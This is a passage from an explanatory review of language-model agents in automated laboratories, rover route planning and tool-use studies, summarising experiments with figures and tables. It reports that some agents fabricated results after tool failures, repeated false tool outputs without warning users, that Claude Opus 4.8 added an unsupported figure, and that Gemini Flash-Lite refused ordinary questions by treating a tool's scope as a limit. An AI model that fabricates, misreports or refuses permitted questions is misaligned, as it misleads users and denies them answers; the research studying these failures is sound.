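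For the comparison with models alone, the researchers graded only written instructions for making seven compounds. GPT-4 with web search got full marks in every trial for four of them and was the only system to give an acceptable answer for ibuprofen. But it did worse than some models without search on two very common compounds, ethyl acetate and benzoic acid.

Coscientist also played a game in which it had 20 tries to find reaction conditions with a high yield. The yields came from published tables rather than new experiments. GPT-4 beat Bayesian optimisation, but the Bayesian program's choices were about as good as random ones throughout, so it may not have been a strong baseline.

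ChemCrow, the system in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024), had 18 chemistry tools and access to IBM's robotic laboratory. It planned and made the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts. When the laboratory's software rejected a procedure, for example because it used too little solvent, ChemCrow revised the procedure until the software accepted it. ChemCrow also helped to find a new coloured compound, which chemists then made. The compound absorbed light most strongly at 336 nanometres, while the target was 369.

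Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow's answers on 14 tasks with those of GPT-4 without tools. They preferred ChemCrow overall, especially on the harder tasks, but GPT-4 alone did better on some easy ones, including how to make DEET. ChemCrow's success in physically making DEET is therefore no evidence that tools improved the plan, though they clearly enabled the system to carry it out. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the same tools could probably have got the same results by using them one at a time.

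All four of ChemCrow's syntheses worked, but a system that failed half the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding four times in a row. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that rare accidents are even harder to rule out with demonstrations of this kind.

### Cheaper protein from 29,527 mixtures

More recent projects run far more experiments. Biologists can make proteins without living cells by mixing DNA with lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, and adding salts, sugars and other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so a good recipe is hard to work out in advance. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design mixtures for the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston.

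The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months, and about 36,000 in the whole project. The cheapest recipe made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published recipe, which cost $698 a gram.

Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote the programs that ran the equipment and replaced stock solutions that were making the results erratic. After the third round, they improved the DNA and the lysate. They then gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed measurements and the paper describing the best published recipe. Performance jumped in the next round, but with so many changes at once, nobody can tell which of them caused it.

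The published prices and yields allow a rough breakdown of the saving:

| | Best published recipe | Cheapest GPT-5 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | About $1,530 | About $1,200 |
| Other ingredients, per litre | About $145 | About $80 |
| Protein made, per litre | 2.4 g | 3.0 g |
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

More than four-fifths of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. GPT-5 does not seem to have chosen those amounts, because the laboratory's standard procedure used the same amount of each in every reaction. GPT-5 still deserves some credit, since it had to find mixtures that worked well with less of both. The higher yield could have come from its recipes, from the staff's better lysate and DNA, or from differences between Ginkgo's laboratory and the one that published the earlier recipe.

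Smith and colleagues compared GPT-5's recipes with a published recipe, not with those found by another search method. Bayesian optimisation, or even random variation around the published recipe, might also have found a cheaper one in 29,527 tries. The result shows that GPT-5 can run a long and useful search, but not how it compares with a conventional program. Luck in picking the winner is a smaller worry, because the team retested its leading recipes in fresh reactions, and the six it lists all cost between $422 and $470 a gram.

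Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had serious design errors. One had too much liquid in its wells, and on the other, a unit-conversion mistake left every mixture with just two sugars. This error rate reflects the work of both GPT-5 and a checking program, which had already rejected designs that broke the laboratory's rules. The team also generated twice as many designs as it needed because some would fail.

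For the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, also scored the designs. Its scores did not obviously help, since the best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs.

### Do agents learn from the results?

An agent can take part in a closed loop without learning from it if it chooses each experiment from what it remembers from training. Shuffling the results before the agent receives them can test for this. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) explains that an agent passes only if its choices change. According to Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *La Agente Óptima*, Gupta and colleagues ran such a test and found that shuffling made almost no difference to their agents' performance. If so, the experiments had almost no influence on those agents' choices.

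This is not true of every agent. Opus 5 had no information indicating that it was mixing dyes, so it must have learned from the measurements to match the targets so quickly. But GPT-5 started with a great deal of knowledge about protein synthesis, and shuffling the results in one of its rounds would show how much it relied on that knowledge.

In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues report a University of Liverpool study in which chemists did better than a language model. Both had 160 experiments to find a good catalyst mixture for producing hydrogen with light. As Möller and colleagues summarise it, the model kept to a narrow range of mixtures and made reasoning errors that people found only by inspecting its work. The chemists tried more varied mixtures and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those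 from two runs of the model.

The chemists also spent 34.7 person-hours thinking, compared with about one hour for the model, which completed experiments twice as fast. A laboratory with cheap experiments and few chemists might still prefer the model.

Combining language models with Bayesian optimisation may work better than using either alone. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and Zhu (2026) found that hybrids of the two did better than Bayesian optimisation alone, although in some cases a language model alone did better still.

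Möller and colleagues built La Agente Óptima, in which a language model sets up a Bayesian optimisation program and intervenes when something goes wrong. They compared it with a campaign that people had directed on the same chemical reaction and equipment.

| | Óptima | Directed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield for the same spending on materials | 58.8% | 63.9% |
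| Experiments that produced nothing | 2 | 27 |

People got a higher yield than Óptima even for the same spending on materials. But Óptima's first 20 experiments balanced yield against the use of chemicals and light, and only the last three aimed for yield alone, so comparing yields puts it at a disadvantage. Its whole campaign cost 13% less, even though the language model cost more than the chemistry. There was only one campaign of each kind, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

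### When the instrument fails

Óptima's other physical test shows how an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a real experiment. Óptima had to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets met a surface at an angle of 65°. One of its first suggestions contained 60% ethanol, but the robot could make mixtures with at most about 50%. The program that Óptima had written recorded this failure as an angle of 180°, as if the robot had made the mixture and measured an angle far from the target. The next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol.

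Óptima then corrected the ethanol limit, but a lamp behind the droplet had moved slightly, so the camera software could not measure two promising mixtures. The program again recorded the missing measurements as 180°, which steered the search away from those mixtures. Óptima eventually detected that missing measurements were being treated as bad results. With the operator's approval, it restarted the search using only the 18 valid measurements.

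Óptima's final mixture, with as much ethanol as the robot could handle, reached 67.8°. The agent concluded that those two ingredients probably could not reach 65° and recommended changing them, which was more useful than continuing to search. Still, a person, not the agent, found that the lamp had moved, and nobody told the agent during the run.

Coscientist had a related problem at a remote laboratory, where an air bubble entered the measuring instrument with the caffeine sample. An agent that receives only a number cannot tell whether the plan or the instrument was at fault, but raw data can help it do so. When one of Óptima's chemical reactions gave a yield of exactly zero, the operator asked Óptima to investigate. It examined the full spectrum, found no signal where the product's should have been, and concluded that the zero was real.

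### Noise, time and cost

Even working instruments give noisy results. In the protein project, repeated tests of the same mixture at first varied by more than 40%. After the staff changed the stock solutions, the typical variation fell to 17%. With four copies of each mixture, two mixtures still had to differ by roughly 24% before the difference was unlikely to be chance. Thousands of tests can show which ingredients help on average, but four copies are too few to distinguish two good mixtures that differ by less than that.

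Experiments are also slow. The protein reactions usually took 20 hours. Óptima's chemistry campaign lasted more than five days, but the equipment was in use for only 34 hours and idle for the other 94, mostly at night and during nearly two days of hardware preparation. A faster language model would not have shortened those delays much.

A result may also not hold under other conditions. The cheapest protein recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells used for robotic screening, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. The team tried another leading recipe on 12 proteins and could detect only nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists other proteins and other versions of the process as untested.

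These results are also the best argument for experiments. GPT-5 could not have learned from any dataset how thousands of untried mixtures would behave in Ginkgo's wells, and a simulator would have needed accurate rules for oxygen, acidity and many interacting chemicals.

### Driving on Mars

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove two routes that Claude had planned. This is a rare case in which an agent had a dataset, a simulator and expert review, and its plans were then carried out in the real world. Signals take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so people cannot steer the rover as it drives and send it a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

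NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Claude received high-resolution orbital images and data on the slope of the ground, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

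Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions. They also made minor changes to the route. In one narrow corridor, images from the ground showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than images from orbit, so the rover's drivers defined that part of the route more precisely. Claude had not received the ground images, and adding them to its data might have prevented this problem.

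The rover drove 210 metres on December 8 and 246 metres on December 10. NASA JPL describes the route as made without input from human route planners, but that can be true only of Claude's draft, because the drivers later changed it. The rover can also steer itself around obstacles between waypoints. Its safe arrival is therefore evidence about the whole system and does not show what would have happened if the rover had followed Claude's first draft.

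Two drives are also too few to show much about rare failures, which matter most here. The Spirit rover got stuck in sand in 2009 and never got out. If one route in 50 ended that way, two drives would still both succeed 96% of the time.

The engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route, according to Anthropic, which sells the model. NASA could test this estimate without any extra driving on Mars. Claude and human drivers would plan the same routes separately, and NASA would compare the hours spent and the number of corrections reviewers made.

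Error rates are available for a related system that is still being tested. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, built an assistant for scientists planning a mission on the Moon. A conventional planner chooses the route. The language model answers questions about the route and reruns the planner when someone wants to compare alternatives.

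The researchers asked 115 questions four times each. GPT-5.4 scored 90.9% for agreement with the planner's output and the mission documents, compared with 26.7% without tools or instructions. It called all the expected tools with the right inputs for only 46.8% of questions, and in all four runs for 41.9%. Some of the other answers may still have been right, because a different tool can sometimes give the same information. But the assistant can also run the wrong calculation and report its result accurately.

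Claude Opus 4.8 chose the right tools slightly more often but tended to add details of its own. When someone asked how much spare time the plan left, its answer included a figure that no tool had produced, 1.4 hours for one part of the route.

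## Experiments in which tools make agents worse

Under Good's theorem, free information cannot lower an ideal reasoner's average result. But language models sometimes do worse when given a tool, even if it works perfectly or they never call it. They can also do worse because a tool is missing or returns a plausible but wrong result. Researchers have isolated these harms by changing one factor at a time.

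### The cost of calling a tool

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave three models school arithmetic problems with distracting text added, such as facts about a similar but irrelevant person. The only tool was a calculator. The researchers then added the parts of tool use one by one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Set-up | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B |
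|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons in writing, no tools | 90.72 | 91.40 | 85.44 |
| Prompt uses the tool-calling format, still no tools | 86.76 | 78.56 | 84.84 |
| Model calls a calculator that returns only a placeholder | 48.84 | 50.92 | 30.64 |
| Calculator works | 76.60 | 75.76 | 52.08 |

The prompt format lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 3.96 points, and the calling protocol lowered it by another 37.92. Getting real calculations from the tool raised it by 27.76, so the model scored 14.12 points lower with a working calculator than with none.

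The total effect is more trustworthy than its parts. A calculator that returns a placeholder adds a protocol and also leaves the model without a number it relied on. A different placeholder could have made the protocol look less harmful and the calculation less valuable by the same amount, without changing the total.

GPT-4.1-mini lost 17.8 points on the original problems, slightly more than on the altered ones, so the distracting text doesn't seem to be the cause either. The most common failure was stopping after too few calculations. When the researchers made the calculator return the correct final answer to the whole problem, GPT-4.1-mini still scored 82.24%, less than it scored without tools.

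The calculator also helped little. Of the 780 questions that GPT-4.1-mini answered correctly with the working calculator but not with the placeholder, it could solve 744 without any tool. On questions that required finding and combining facts, the model lost only 0.62 points with tools. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a tool duplicates something the model already does well. The models are small or old. Scheduling satellites also involves much harder calculations than school arithmetic, so real computation should help more there.

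To address this, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide, whenever the agent tried to finish, whether it should first take another step with the tool. On new problems, this check raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%, and to 74.9% when the agent also had to review each calculation. GPT-4.1-mini gained less than one point. Both models still scored lower than they did without tools, so removing the calculator would be better on problems like these.

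### A tool that goes unused

A tool can make a model less accurate just by being available. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions from ten subjects, with and without a related tool that could not answer them. For example, a model was asked which atmospheric layer contains most weather while it had a tool for looking up the current weather. On average, correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it.

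| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool | Correct with the tool and an instruction on scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
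| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Llama often called the useless tool, which may explain many of its failures, but Flash-Lite hardly ever did. Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, but with the weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to answer.

The four-sentence instruction in the last column says that tools are optional and do not restrict the questions the model may answer. It raised the average from 63.5% to 88.0%. On questions that did need the tool, Llama's score rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, but four of the six models did worse. GPT-OSS 20B, which had no problem to fix, called the tool for 72.4% of those questions, down from 94.4%. Developers should therefore test the instruction on their own model before adopting it.

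The researchers asked each question once per condition, and the questions were general knowledge, so the size of the effect on a planning agent is unknown. But a planner also has to combine what it knows with what its tools return, so an agent with a battery simulator would schedule poorly if it declined to consider anything except batteries.

### Acting before looking

An agent that can inspect its surroundings as it works should do at least as well as a planner that has to write the whole plan in advance. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this for their test, which has 40 solvable and ten unsolvable tasks. The proof describes an agent that copies the planner:

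1. The agent makes four queries. They return the objects, the possible actions and their rules, the current state and the goal, which is everything the planner receives.
2. It runs the same planner internally to get a complete plan.
3. It carries out the plan one action at a time and then declares that it has finished.

These tasks involve no randomness and no other agents, so a valid plan works when the agent carries it out. A ten-step plan takes 4 + 10 + 1 = 15 calls. The agent's limit is 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever is greater, and every successful plan in the study fitted within it. The environment therefore doesn't explain why an agent does worse than the planner.

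The agents did worse than the models that planned in advance. The best planner, GPT-4o with an instruction to reason step by step, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks, while the best agent, also GPT-4o, solved 40%. The instruction accounts for part of this difference, since GPT-4o solved 57.5% when planning in advance with a plain prompt. But all four models did worse as agents than with the plain prompt, so the direction of the result is fairly convincing even though each set-up ran only once.

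A run ends immediately as a failure if the agent attempts an action whose preconditions do not hold. This rule, which represents cases where the action would be dangerous or physically impossible, ended about two-thirds of the agents' runs on solvable tasks. It is fair to the agents in comparison with the planners, because one illegal step also invalidates a written plan. But it deprives agents of error messages they can often learn from, and the researchers accept that a gentler rule would help them.

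The agents could have avoided many illegal actions by checking the current state first, as their instructions advised when they were unsure, but they checked before only 7.3% of their actions. This explains why the agents gained nothing from being able to check the state, but not why they did worse than planners that couldn't. The researchers suspect they did worse because they committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan.

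Adding a critic, the same model with a second prompt to review each action, did not help. Illegal actions ended about as many runs as before, and 15% of runs now used up all their calls because each rejected action counted as a call. The critic received the same history as the agent and could not query the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a conventional validator that blocks illegal actions, but they have not tested whether the agents would recover after a block.

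Planners and agents recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 runs, and 13 of the planners' 22 successes were on one task, in which a robot could not pick anything up. They wrongly gave up in only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks. All four models predate the current generation and none was trained to reason at length. GPT-5.6 scored 97% on TREK's impossible travel requests, which suggests that this weakness is now much smaller, although those tasks are quite different.

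### Missing and broken tools

Companies may have thousands of tools, some of them broken. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 327 customer-service tasks for a shop, with 1,665 tools. An agent has to search for tools by description and use each tool's output as the next one's input. Every task needs at least five different tools.

The researchers then replaced some of the necessary tools. A replacement might return an error message, do something slightly different, or silently return nonsense, such as a refund status of "tuna". They always left at least one route to completing the task. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks with no tools replaced, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when the remaining route was the longest.

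The 11.4% shows how badly the agent recovers when its first route fails. The figure also partly reflects the length of the route, since a longer route is harder even when every tool on it works. It does not show that GPT-5.4 would have done better without tools, because the shop's records are invented and no model could guess them. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well when one call in five hit an artificial fault. The results probably differ because a blocked tool stays blocked, so the agent has to change its plan.

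Tools that returned nonsense values without warning did more damage than error messages or lookalike tools, because agents passed the bad values on to the next tool. Even with no tools blocked, in 72.4% of its failed runs GPT-5.4 made some progress, then took a wrong turn and never made progress again. The agent had already found a tool that would have helped before most of the wrong turns in the models' failed runs.

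Making agents explore longer did not solve the problem. Whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times. Most models gained less than five points, even though the message implied that the answer was wrong.

### Plausible but wrong results

Even an attentive agent may miss a battery reading of 62% when the true charge is 48%, though it would easily spot a value like "tuna". Simulators can produce such plausible errors even after passing a reasonable test. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) warn that a simulator written by a language model can reproduce past records and still answer what-if questions wrongly, for instance by applying a change to the wrong records.

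The most careful test of such errors is by Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They found which questions each of 14 models could answer without tools, then gave the models a tool and altered its output. In the arithmetic test, for example, a program ran correctly but returned a number that was too large or too small, sometimes with the wrong sign. In the search test, web pages named a former office-holder as the current one.

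On questions that they could answer alone, the models gave the tool's false answer 33.5% of the time in arithmetic and 56.4% of the time with web search. The averages hide big differences, even among recent models:

| Model | False answers adopted in arithmetic | False answers adopted from web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.1% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.8% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 7.1% | 21.3% |
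| Muse Glimmer-30B | 4.7% | 59.1% |

Relying on a search result is often sensible because the facts may have changed since the model's training, but this reason does not apply to arithmetic or to which animal first orbited the Earth. All 14 models initially gave the correct animal, the dog Laika, but several switched to the monkey Albert II after reading the altered pages.

Some models apparently detected the problem but still gave the wrong answer. When Qwen3-235B adopted a false number in arithmetic, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and the correct value 64% of the time. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search result or number included a warning to the user. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when they came from the code tool but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output, although the two set-ups also differed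 in other ways.

Errors from two tools can add up, as they might in a planning system that feeds database readings to a simulator. Six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got over 98% of the tasks right when both tools returned correct results and at most about 26% when both returned false ones.

Agents also sometimes reject correct results from their tools, so telling them to distrust tools is not a complete answer. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined the errors of four models on four sets of mathematics problems. For every model on every set, at least 15% of the errors occurred when the tool was right and the model kept its own wrong answer.

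### Second attempts, warnings and permission to give up

An agent's ability to recover from a false tool result depends mostly on whether it can also get a true one. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* altered one important tool output, but no later ones, in runs that had originally succeeded. The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged, usually without mentioning the error.

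Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested data-analysis agents in a similar way. The tool gave one false result, such as the right revenue for the wrong shop, but the original table remained correct. The false result lowered the success rate of agents using a GPT model by 26 to 39 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate was 89% on one attempt and 100% when the agent did the whole task again and submitted its second answer.

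Using a second attempt to check the first answer worked no better than starting again. In a further experiment on public data, when the tool had gone back to normal, fresh attempts were right 48 times out of 48 and reviews of the first answer were right 47 times. When every relevant value stayed false, both were right zero times out of 48. Rerunning a simulator with a faulty battery model is like the second case, because the fault remains.

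Prompts that ask agents to verify suspicious results have helped only a little. The best one in Yang and colleagues' test lowered the adoption of false results from 40.2% to 30.4% in arithmetic and from 75.4% to 70.0% in web search, without reducing accuracy when the tools were right. A prompt to compare results with the model's own knowledge worked slightly better for search, but it reduced accuracy by 3.3 points when the results were correct. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, likewise found it easier to make agents look for errors than to make them fix the ones they found.

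Letting an agent admit failure has a much larger effect. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents often gave a number even after a warning that the tool's result was suspect. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. The prompt did not increase the number of right answers. But a satellite operator is usually better off with no plan than with a bad one, and can then fix the tool.

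When a tool visibly returns nothing useful, requiring the agent to state whether the tool worked before it answers can reduce fabrication. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents confidently stated a result they had never obtained in 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found that 14.1% of responses after a failure either invented a value or gave a false reason for declining. When they added a sentence to the prompt requiring the model to write, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, the rate fell to 0.87%.

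### Stating what each tool needs

An agent can also go wrong by calling a working tool too early. Tool descriptions usually list a tool's inputs, but not what must be true before the agent uses it. *Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) adds preconditions and effects to these descriptions, like those of a PDDL action. For example, a tool that changes a calendar entry needs the entry's identifier, which a search tool can supply. A filter then hides every tool the agent does not need at that moment.

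A language model wrote these descriptions from each tool's documentation and records of past use. The researchers tested them on 102 office tasks with 100 tools, using four models.

| Tools the agent could choose from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 77.5% |
| Five chosen by keyword | 62.0% |
| Chosen by the generated preconditions and effects | 98.0% |
| Chosen by preconditions and effects written by hand | 99.0% |

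The keyword result shows that a shorter list is not enough, because it may leave out the tool the agent needs. The records of past use also mattered, since with documentation alone the filter offered the right next tool at only 84% of steps. This was partly because the documentation described the result of a calendar search as a list of events, without mentioning the identifier.

The 98% figure is weaker evidence about agents than it looks, because the filter left exactly one tool visible at each step. This fixed the order of the actions, so the model only had to fill in the details, which is close to letting a conventional planner do the planning. The records came mostly from correct solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, and the tools were imitations that never failed. The method could still suit a field with stable procedures, but a wrong precondition would hide a tool that the agent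 needed.

### Which harms stronger models may avoid

Calling tools will probably lower performance less as models improve. Qwen3-32B lost 16 points with the calculator while the smaller Qwen3-4B lost 33, and in the building-data study the experts' functions hurt the weaker model but not the stronger one. Neither comparison includes a current frontier model. The best indirect evidence is *Crucible*, in which all 14 models did better on chemical research with tools than without them, so any loss from the calling format was smaller than the gain from the tools.

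A model's general ability does not reliably predict how much unused tools harm it. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a third of its correct answers, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost almost none. The difference more likely comes from how developers trained each model to treat its tools, so a later version could fix the problem or make it worse.

Yang and colleagues also ran their web-search test on four strong models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, with a smaller set of questions. All four still adopted about half of the false answers. On questions they had answered correctly without tools, they adopted the false answer 33% to 40% of the time. That is lower than the 56% average of the 14 other models, but still high for avoidable mistakes.

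More reasoning does not reliably help. Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer false results than the ordinary versions. But in the 1,920 trials with faulty tools in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), reasoning versions noticed faults less often than ordinary ones and recovered no better overall.

Some false tool results will mislead any model, however capable. If a satellite reports a 62% charge and the agent has no other information that depends on the battery, the agent cannot discover that the true figure is 48%. If it also had records showing that the charge was 50% an hour ago and that the satellite has been in shadow since, a better model might catch the error.
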